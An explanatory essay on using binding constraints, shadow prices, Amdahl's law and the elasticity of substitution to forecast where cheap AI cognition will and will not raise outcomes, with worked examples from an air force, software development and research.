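# Using Binding Constraints to Forecast Where Advanced AI Will and Will Not Transform Outcomes

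## What a binding constraint is and why forecasts of AI depend on it

A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits an outcome. Relaxing it improves the outcome, while relaxing other factors does little. The term comes from economics and the mathematics of planning. It matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI makes cognition much cheaper but leaves the cost of most other inputs roughly unchanged. Cognition here means mental work that AI can do or may soon do, such as analysis, writing, design, coding and planning. Making it cheaper changes an outcome only where a shortage of cognition was limiting that outcome.

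The economist Noah Smith compares research mathematics with road freight in his newsletter, Noahpinion. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, while employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher than it was a decade ago. A proof takes thinking and verification (checking that work is correct or does what it should), and not much else. Moving a load of timber takes a truck, fuel, a road and, in most places, still a driver. AI might plan a better route, but even if it also took over the driving, the load would still need the truck, the fuel and the road.

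As of December 2026, the supply of cognition is already large. AI models have settled open questions in quantum cryptography and algebra, write excellent code, and do a wide range of other work at a screen better than most people. A firm that wants more of this work can run more copies if it has the chips and electricity, which was never possible with staff, though physical work still needs robots or people. Yet Smith observes in Noahpinion that most people who use AI every day still commute, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck much as before, and that productivity growth has been decent but not spectacular.

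### Planes and pilots

The standard illustration builds on a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. He gave no numbers, so the example below adds some.

Suppose the air force has 20 planes, each able to make three flights a day, and 24 pilots, each able to fly twice a day. The planes allow 60 flights and the pilots allow 48, so the air force can make 48. Pilots are the binding constraint. Planes have slack, meaning there are already enough of them, so another plane would add no flights. The table shows what happens as the air force hires more pilots but keeps the same 20 planes.

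| Pilots | Flights the pilots allow | Flights the planes allow | Flights made | One more pilot adds | One more plane adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | 60 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns show shadow prices. A factor's shadow price is how much the outcome would improve if one more unit of it were available, measured here in flights rather than money. Each pilot up to the thirtieth adds two flights, and further pilots add none. With 40 pilots, only another plane would increase the number of flights. With exactly 30, adding just a pilot or just a plane has no effect, but adding one of each allows two more flights.

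Planes and pilots behave this way because they are complements, which means that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In this air force, σ is zero. Whenever σ is below 1, every input is essential, meaning that output falls towards zero as any one input does, however much there is of the others. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can eventually replace the other.

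A shadow price holds only for small changes, according to the notes on linear programming at UNAM, Mexico's national university. This limit matters for forecasts of AI, which is not a small change. A thousand free pilots would add only 12 flights to the existing 48, although a shadow price of two flights per pilot might lead someone to forecast 2,000 more. That 25 percent gain is the ceiling, the largest improvement possible if some tasks became free and instant while the rest stayed as they are.

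Forecasters rarely know capacities this exactly. More often they know how money is spent, so they use the cost share, s, the fraction of total spending that goes to a given set of tasks. If pilots' pay took 30 percent of the air force's budget, s would be 0.3. A cost share is different from a shadow price, though the two are easily confused. Pilots are paid whether they are scarce or idle, so a large wage bill for mental work does not by itself show that a shortage of mental work is limiting the outcome.

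### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version of this idea dates to 1826, when the German agronomist Carl Sprengel proposed that the scarcest nutrient, relative to what a plant needs, sets the plant's growth. Justus von Liebig's books of 1840 and 1855 made the rule famous, and it now carries his name, though *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* traces it back to Sprengel. Real plants do not follow it strictly. According to *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, one comparison across eleven sets of growth data favored a model in which the contributions of the nutrients add up. *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws* describes a gradual change in microbes. As one nutrient becomes plentiful, other resources inside the cell start to limit growth, and each further dose adds a little less. The sharp corner at 30 pilots is likewise a simplification, since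 most constraints bind gradually.

Shadow prices came out of wartime and Soviet planning. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, credits the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with attaching such prices to the resources of Soviet industry in 1939. George Dantzig and others rediscovered the general method in the West, prompted at first by the United States Air Force's scheduling problems, and it became known as linear programming. One of its rules, which states the idea of slack formally, is that a good has a price of zero if any of it is left unused.

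Eliyahu Goldratt introduced the idea to factory managers in his 1984 novel, *The Goal*, and called it the theory of constraints. LitCharts' guide to *The Goal* defines a bottleneck as any resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it. More loosely, a bottleneck is a step or input that holds back the whole process, which growth economists also call a "weak link". Speeding up a machine upstream of the bottleneck only adds to the pile of half-finished parts.

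*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) shifted the argument from quantity to quality. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, each task preserves some fraction of the product's value, and output depends on all the fractions multiplied together. Two mediocre workers can't substitute for one good one. If nine of ten tasks are done at 0.9 and one at 0.5, the product keeps about 19 percent of its full value. If AI made the nine perfect, the product would keep 50 percent, and only improving the tenth task could raise that further.

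Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) examines what happens to an economy when some activities improve and others cannot. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and always will. As the progressive industries become more productive, wages rise everywhere, so the quintet becomes more expensive. If people insist on the same mix of goods, a growing share of the workforce ends up in the slowly improving activities. The Baumol effect is the tendency of these activities to take a growing share of spending and hold down overall growth. Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, found the effect in American data from 1948 to 2001, when stagnant industries had rising relative prices and the shift towards them tended to lower overall productivity growth.

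### Amodei's question

Amodei used the air force example to propose that people speak of the marginal returns to intelligence, just as economists speak of the marginal returns to labor or land. The term means how much an outcome improves when more or better thinking is applied to it. For any task, one would ask how much being smarter helps and how soon. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has since opened a paper on AI with the phrase.

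Amodei was arguing against two positions at once. One holds that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days. The other holds that data and social factors already set the pace of progress, so that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thought both wrong and expected the truth to vary by field. As a start on working out how, he offered a guess at the factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

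- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. A large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence shortens.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer physicist would face the same shortage.
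- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so enormous gains in computing buy only slightly longer predictions. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring a thousand times more precisely gains three weeks.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, the requirements on clinical trials, habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked and that regulation or misplaced fear then held back.
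- Physical laws. Nothing outruns light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

The list is a good prompt but is incomplete. It omits verification, and it has no separate entry for ordinary capital, such as planes, buildings and machines, or for demand, even though an outcome can stall because nobody wants more of the product.

Amodei also distinguishes between the short run and the long run, which matters more than the list itself. Limits that are hard in the short run can soften over time because intelligence can help overcome them. It might help researchers learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. In the air force example, 20 planes making three flights a day each leave ten of the 40 pilots idle. Suppose those ten spend a year improving maintenance, so that each plane can make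 four flights a day. When they return to flying, the force can make 80 flights a day, although the limit of 60 was correct for the year in which it was calculated. Of the five factors, Amodei regards only physical laws as absolute, and he expects intelligence to get around much of the rest. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Some researchers suspect a different limit, in thinking itself. Noahpinion collects several versions of this argument. The AI researcher François Chollet compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, where past some point further improvement is slight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many real tasks, such as forecasting elections, most of the remaining error is irreducible and trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. This limit resembles Amodei's intrinsic complexity,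 but it leads to a different forecast than a bottleneck does. A bottleneck such as a shortage of planes can be removed by buying more planes, but no added resource would remove irreducible error.

Smith replies that AI does not need to be much smarter than a person to matter. It can run as many copies as there are chips for, and it can take in more detail than any person, such as the thousands of small unwritten tricks that factory workers use to get good results. Smith is right, and this is a reason to ask separately whether an outcome would improve with better thinking and whether it would improve with more thinking of the present quality. For example, a hospital with a backlog of routine scans may need only more thinking of the present quality.

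### Why a forecast of capabilities is not enough

Most AI forecasts start with what the models can do now and extend the trend. This method has two problems, and the first is that the trend itself is a poor guide. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes how badly such forecasts have done. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged what computers could do by what programmers could write down as rules, and machine learning soon made that standard obsolete. Economists then described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, shortly before it began to write essays and software. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do left out programming and mathematics. Erdil concludes that extrapolating from current abilities will greatly underestimate future progress, because most of the gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform.

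But even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would not be enough to predict the outcome. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A perfect forecast of chips in 1975 would have been almost no help in predicting wages. Jones thinks that AI may well speed up economic growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He and Amodei disagree largely about timing.

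Starting from the constraint avoids part of this problem. The forecaster asks what would happen to an outcome if cognition were free and instant, rather than guessing how good the models will be in 2030. If the outcome would change very little, disagreements about timelines hardly matter for it. The method still requires some capability forecasting, because someone must decide which tasks count as cognition, and that boundary moves. It also works less well for harm. Jones notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks, since a person who wants to bring down a system has to break only one link.

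### The steps of the method

The order below saves work because a ceiling takes an afternoon to calculate, and a low one can be enough to make the forecast without identifying the binding factor.

1. Choose an outcome that somebody measures, and map the steps that produce it. "Health" is too vague, while "new medicines approved per year" will do.
2. Calculate the ceiling, using the share of cost or time that goes to cognition.
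3. Test which factor binds now (there are four tests for this), and ask which would bind next if that one gave way.
4. Compare the case with earlier technologies. The aim is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to give a starting estimate, including an estimate of how long people took to get round the constraint.
5. Add the effects up for the economy, allowing for σ and for the Baumol effect. Large gains in a few activities can add up to a modest total.
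6. State the forecast as a number with a date and a probability, so that anyone can later score it.

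## Choosing the outcome and mapping the steps that produce it

A forecast should be specific enough that people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true. "AI will double programmers' output" is too vague. The forecaster has to state what to count, for whom and by when, and whether the quantity is a level, a rate or a speed. A level is an amount at one moment, such as the number of apps in a store. A rate is an amount per month or year, such as new apps per month. A speed is how long one item takes from start to finish.

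### Stating the outcome

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set an unusually precise goal, which was to use AI to double the company's merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues review and then merge or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

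The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but the size of the gain depends on how it is defined. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold. Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers who produced nothing that month, rose 2.3-fold. The total across the company, which was also hiring, rose 3.1-fold. He and colleagues could link only about a 1.5-fold gain to each developer's own use of AI. A forecast of "at least a doubling" would be correct under all of these definitions except the last.

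The lowest figure comes from comparing each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started and rose further as use accumulated. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Some of it may also be due to AI, through better models or automated reviewers, so the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times. Nobody can observe the same company without AI, so it is safer to forecast the total, which can be counted, and to state separately the total expected without AI.

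AI's measured effect on output also depends on whose output is counted. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

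Rate and speed can move in opposite directions. While the company's rate doubled, pull requests written with AI took about 22 percent longer from first saved change to final decision than similar ones by the same person in the same month. Both can happen because many changes can be in progress at once. A forecast that "software development will get faster" would therefore be correct only if "faster" referred to the rate.

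### Why activity is a poor stand-in

The company had a precise goal, but based it on an activity, merging changes. Customers want software that works, and a merged change may not bring them closer to it.

Science has the same problem. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). arXiv then tightened its limit on submissions per person, but still received about 42,000 papers in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). Knowledge may be growing faster too, but the number of papers no longer shows by how much. Boboris notes that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce. A paper was therefore some evidence of months of work,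 and AI has made that evidence weaker. This makes measures of activity least reliable for the work that AI helps with most.

A forecaster who is considering a count as the outcome can test it by asking whether someone could use AI to double it without making the people it is meant to serve any better off. If so, the forecaster should choose an outcome closer to what those people want. However, final outcomes take longer to appear and depend on more things besides AI, so a reasonable compromise is the last point in the process that somebody will measure before the forecast's deadline.

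When only an activity measure exists, other data can at least show whether people are inflating it. He et al. looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that the code was valuable, because a mediocre feature that nobody uses is rarely worth undoing.

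### Drawing the map

Once the outcome is fixed, the forecaster maps the steps that lead to it:

1. List the steps backwards, starting from the outcome and asking what has to happen immediately before it.
2. Mark which steps run in sequence and which in parallel. Times in sequence add up, while among parallel steps only the slowest affects the finishing date.
3. Record how long each step takes, with working time and waiting time kept apart.
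4. Record what each step costs.
5. Record how often each step fails. At the company the share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, so 100 merged changes required 118 attempts instead of 110.
6. Estimate how much of each step's time and cost is cognition.

The second item can decide the forecast on its own. Suppose an app takes four weeks to code and two weeks to test, and getting a license for its map data takes ten weeks but can happen alongside the coding. If testing needs both the code and the license, the app takes twelve weeks, even if AI cuts the coding time to zero.

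Part of the company's map looks like this. The times compare pull requests written with AI to similar ones written without it.

| Step, in sequence | Time | Cost | Failure | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the change | 3% shorter | About $19 of AI use, plus staff time | No figure | Nearly all |
| Wait for a reviewer | 15% longer | Delay | No figure | None |
| Review the change and decide | 20% longer | Staff time | About 15% not merged | Nearly all |

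The $19 is the average developer's monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool there, divided by the number of pull requests. The same calculation for nine months earlier gives less than $2.

Reviewing is hard to classify in the last column. It is mental work that AI can do, but many firms still want a person to do some of it. The map should record both facts, because the estimate of what free cognition could add will depend heavily on whether reviewing counts as cognition.

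Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* offers five categories for steps that are less obviously mental or physical: deep thinking, routine labor, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two and parts of the others. Duraisamy's rough guess is that AI could address 90 percent of what slows pure mathematics and 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation. He warns that the categories affect each other. For instance, a better theory can make an experiment unnecessary.

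Some processes loop back to earlier steps. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing a test and carrying it out, and note that researchers often return to an earlier stage. A map can include these loops by recording how often work goes back. If half of all designs have to be redone, each success takes two rounds of design on average.

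The forecaster must also decide how the steps combine. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivity of the four stages together, so doubling any one of them doubles the output of science. This assumption is convenient but strong, because it means no stage ever has slack. In the air force example, the scarcer of planes and pilots sets the number of flights, so doubling the other adds no flights.

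### From code to use

The company's records stop at merged changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the process further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI without leaving any public trace.

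They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table adds the effects of all three, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and shows the company's results beside them.

| Step | Demirer and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× | 2.2× |
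| Files changed | 3.9× | – |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8× | – |
| Pull requests | 2.5× | 1.8× |
| Share of pull requests that undo earlier work | – | No rise |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× | – |
| Releases | 1.3× | – |
| New iPhone apps per month, all publishers | From 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 | – |
| Use of new apps in their first three months | No rise | – |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, and releases rose by 30 percent. The company's figures still include some changes that affected everyone, so its pull requests rise 1.8 times in the table but 1.5 times in the stricter estimate.

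The headline gain of 180 percent needs care because Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage gain, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109 percent on this measure, but by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and only 62 percent among the most active. Weighting each quarter of developers by how much they wrote beforehand gives a gain of about 70 percent, which is closer to the increase in total code.

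The release figure covers different people because it leaves out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, which is most of the sample. The same decline from code to releases appears at every level of activity, so this mismatch can't explain all of it. But the release figure does exclude people who used AI to publish their first program, and they may be one reason new iPhone apps increased much more than releases per developer.

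### What could explain the gap

The data rule out some explanations fairly well. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines but should not affect the number of commits or releases. Autocomplete shows the same decline even though a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Even if timing explained that entire rise, most of AI's effect on commits would remain.

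Their preferred explanation is that people still do the later steps, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release, at roughly the old pace. This fits the pattern well, but developers may also be putting more improvements into each version. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release contains about twice as many commits as before. A count of releases doesn't show whether those extra commits improve the program. The usage figures don't show this either, because they cover only newly launched apps, and many improvements go into programs that people already have.

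The flat use of new apps has at least three possible causes. The additional apps may be poor, people may have no more attention to give them (a limit on demand), or a good app may need more than three months to gain users. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell these causes apart. They do claim to have ruled out that people are switching to new apps that suit them better, because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

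That conclusion seems too strong. The share of new apps that found a small audience fell from 21 to 14 percent, but a 50 percent increase in launches would offset that, and launches had at least doubled by April 2026. If the share has stayed near 14 percent, more new apps are finding a small audience each month than before, even though total ratings have not risen. The forecast could therefore depend on whether the outcome is the number of new apps with at least ten ratings or the total ratings of new apps.

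### How finely to divide the steps

Steps that are too coarse hide the bottleneck. Someone who treated each change at the company as a single step would see only that changes written with AI took 22 percent longer, and might conclude that AI slows programmers down. Splitting the step shows that writing became slightly quicker and the delay came afterwards.

Dividing the process too finely causes the opposite error, because each additional step in a model can absorb some of the gain. Demirer and colleagues model each step as a combination of the output of the step below and human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two are strong complements. When output from the step below is multiplied by G, the step's own output is multiplied by

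(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

With these values, unlimited code reduces G⁻³ to zero and raises the next step's output by 59 percent. Applying the formula again reduces the gain to 32 percent after two steps and about 9 percent after five. The maximum gain a forecaster would allow therefore depends on how many steps they draw between code and release, and anyone who changes that number has to estimate the values again.

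The agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, more than twice the increase the five-step version allows even with unlimited code, so they must also be helping with steps after writing code. Agents that work alone even open pull requests themselves. They raised pull requests by 72 percent and commits by only 34 percent, which could not happen if every gain had to come through commits and got smaller by the next step.

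A step is worth splitting when different people do its parts or when AI speeds up those parts by different amounts. Before keeping a step, the forecaster should ask whether the outcome could happen without it. At the company, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, so a forecaster who treated human review as compulsory would have set the limit on output too low. It helps to mark which steps physics, the law or the customer requires, and which the organization chose and could drop.

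## Calculating the most that free cognition could add

The ceiling depends partly on the free tasks' share of the process, which the forecaster can read off the map. It also depends on how far an abundance of those tasks can compensate for a shortage of everything else, which nobody knows at all well.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest version comes from computer science. Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a program, and it works equally well for any sequence of steps. If tasks that take a fraction f of the total time become k times faster, then

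speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. It is the sum of 1 − f for the tasks that have not changed and f/k for those that have. If a 100-day project includes 30 days of cognition, f is 0.3. If AI does the cognition ten times faster (k = 10), those 30 days shrink to 3 and the project takes 73 days, a speedup of 100/73, or about 1.37.

| How much faster cognition becomes (k) | Speedup if f = 0.3 | Speedup if f = 0.9 |
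|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 5.26 |
| 100 times | 1.42 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | 10 |

When f is 0.3, making cognition ten times faster brings most of the possible gain. People who disagree about whether AI will be ten or a thousand times faster than a person should therefore make almost the same forecast for this project.

Small errors in f matter more when f is high. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ceiling from 10 to 20, whereas raising it from 0.3 to 0.35 only moves the ceiling from 1.43 to 1.54. High ceilings are the least reliable because they depend on a small remainder, 1 − f, that is easy to misjudge.

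Only steps that affect the finishing date belong in f, so in the earlier example, the coding that overlapped with the wait for a map license would not count.

### Making some tasks free

Amdahl's law assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, but people use more of an input when its price falls. An engineer with free simulations might run a thousand of them and build two prototypes instead of five. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) account for this substitution with a constant elasticity of substitution production function, a standard formula for combining inputs. They then ask how GDP would change if machines did some set of tasks with infinite productivity.

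Call the output of the tasks that become free F, and the output of all the other tasks R. Total output Y then follows

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × F^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ),

where a and b are fixed weights. If σ is 0.5, every exponent is −1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = a/F + b/R. The ceiling follows in four steps, for any σ below 1:

1. In competitive markets, the cost share of each group of tasks equals its term on the right divided by the total on the left. The F term is therefore a fraction s of the total, and the R term is 1 − s.
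2. Let F grow without limit. Its exponent is negative, so its term falls to zero.
3. Only the R term remains, so the left-hand side falls to 1 − s times its old value.
4. Undoing the exponent shows that output has grown by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. According to the formula, unlimited software would add 0.9 percent to GDP if σ is 0.3, 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and 6 percent if σ is 0.75. Charles Jones told a Stanford reunion in May 2026 that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer". That holds only if σ is about 0.5, where the gain equals software's cost share. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than half as large.

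Jones and Tonetti's second example is all cognitive work. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for work that could be done remotely at a computer, which makes s one third. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by 19 percent (they report 18), or about nine years of growth at 2 percent a year. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and with σ at 0.75 GDP would be 3.4 times as large. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

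### A ceiling for research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to outcomes narrower than GDP. The outcome can be any measurable research goal, such as a new drug for a particular cancer. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. "Machines" include AI, microscopes, telescopes and everything else that isn't labor.

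The gain from better machines depends on three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, θ. θ determines how the results of separate tasks combine into progress. If θ is 1, progress depends on their ordinary average, so strong results on one task make up for weak results on another. If θ is −1, progress depends on their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at 1, and one improves without limit. The ordinary average then grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. θ is related to σ by σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 is the same as a σ of 0.5.

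Suppose machines become infinitely productive, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 / (ρ × (1 − s)))^(1/(1−σ)),

where s is now the share of the research budget that goes to machines. American and OECD statistics put it at about one third. With θ at −1 the outer exponent is 2, which makes the limits easy to work out:

- If people keep all their present tasks, ρ is 1. The bracket is 1.5, and the limit is 1.5² = 2.25 times.
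- If machines take over a quarter of human tasks, ρ is 0.75. The bracket is 2, and the limit is 4 times.
- If they take over 90 percent, ρ is 0.1. The bracket is 15, and the limit is 225 times.

Only infinitely good machines would reach these limits. The table uses Benjamin Jones's full formula, and his assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks, to show what less capable machines would achieve.

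| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than today's | 10 times better | 100 times better | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.25× |
| 25% | 1.2× | 2.5× | 3.4× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.4× | 4.1× | 6.8× | 9× |
| 90% | 2.0× | 14× | 59× | 225× |

Giving machines more tasks (moving down the table) matters more than making them more intelligent (moving right), except in the first column. If machines take over no more tasks, even infinite machine intelligence barely doubles the rate of progress. Progress can't speed up tenfold, Benjamin Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, until machines take over about half of what human researchers do. But if machines did every human task and were no better than today's, progress would speed up only 2.25 times.

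The bottom right of the table needs the most caution. The figure of 225 for automating 90 percent of research holds only if machines are infinitely productive. If they were ten times better, the figure would be 14. All the figures in the table describe the initial jump in the rate of progress, and the gain will shrink over time if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

The top row probably overstates how much AI could add. A third of research spending goes to things other than labor, and much of that third pays for buildings, materials and equipment that AI can't replace. Benjamin Jones therefore also calculates the limit if AI does only half of the non-labor tasks. With no new automation, it falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

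### Why the same numbers give 1.5 and 2.25

With s at one third and σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5 and Benjamin Jones's gives 2.25. The difference comes from what happens to the money that used to pay for the now-free tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's example holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, so the people and machines that did the free tasks add nothing elsewhere. Their simulations of growth over time do let people and machines move between tasks. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory spends its whole budget on the remaining tasks. These used to get two thirds of the money and now get all of it, which is 1.5 times as much. Output grows by a factor of 1.5 because some tasks are free and by another factor of 1.5 because the rest are better funded, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general, moving the money multiplies the first ceiling by 1/(1−s), which changes the exponent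 from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

| σ | Gain if the freed money stays unused (s = 1/3) | Gain if it moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the top right entry. It assumes a fixed recipe, so σ is zero, but whoever finishes one step early goes straight on to the next, so no time is wasted.

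The choice of formula depends on whether more money or staff would help with the remaining tasks. A laboratory that saves on data analysis can usually buy more experiments. A developer waiting for a planning office can't spend the saved salaries on a faster decision, so the lower ceiling applies. For a whole economy, the answer depends on the deadline, because office workers can retrain as electricians in five years but not in five months. If it isn't clear how much money or staff can move to the remaining tasks, the two ceilings give a range.

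### How well anyone knows σ

The gap between the two formulas is small compared with the uncertainty about σ. For research, Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields by observing how results changed as the inputs varied. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. The inputs that varied were people, so the study is good evidence about how far a strong researcher makes up for a weak one, but much more indirect evidence about how far unlimited AI would make up for a shortage of experiments.

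He also argues from experience that θ must be low. Like Charles Jones, he points to how fast computers invert matrices and notes that economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight just as dramatically. These cases are evidence against a σ of 1 or more, but we can't use them to tell 0.3 from 0.7, because a task with a small cost share brings modest gains at either value. No one knows how slowly economics would have advanced without computers, either.

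For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of σ between capital and labor. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues of many such estimates, with a mean of 0.3, and newer work that finds 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than σ between capital and labor, because a firm facing higher wages can also give some of its workers' tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This supports a value below 1 for σ between tasks, but given the newer estimates, 0.3 is only one of several reasonable choices.

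They also point to the share of income paid for computers. If σ is below 1, a set of tasks that becomes much cheaper should take a shrinking share of income. The share going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The fall is consistent with a σ below 1, but it isn't enough to determine σ, because people kept finding new tasks for computers, which pushed the share up at the same time.

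σ is hard to measure in AI research, as the most direct attempt shows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to salaries. If computing can replace researchers, the companies should have begun using much more of it per employee, and the size of that response gives σ.

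Their simplest calculation gives 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. The second counts the near-full-size experiments each company could run, because experiments become more expensive as the companies' largest models grow. It gives −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Both results come from 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result also depends heavily on how they calculate the price of computing. With a different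 calculation, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough for a ceiling to exist.

Other researchers simply choose a value. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes 0.61 from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. His ceiling for AI research has the same form as Benjamin Jones's. If AI halves the share of tasks that only people can do, the ceiling doubles at a value of 0, rises sixfold at 0.61 and 59-fold at 0.83.

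| Source of the estimate | What it compares | σ | Ceiling for s = 1/3, if freed money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones | Researchers with each other | About 0.5 | 2.25× |
| Review by Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labor | 0.3 | 1.8× |
| Newer work cited by Jones and Tonetti | Capital and labor | 0.4–0.7 | 2.0–3.9× |
| Whitfill and Wu | Research computing and staff | About 0, or 2.58 | 1.5×, or none |
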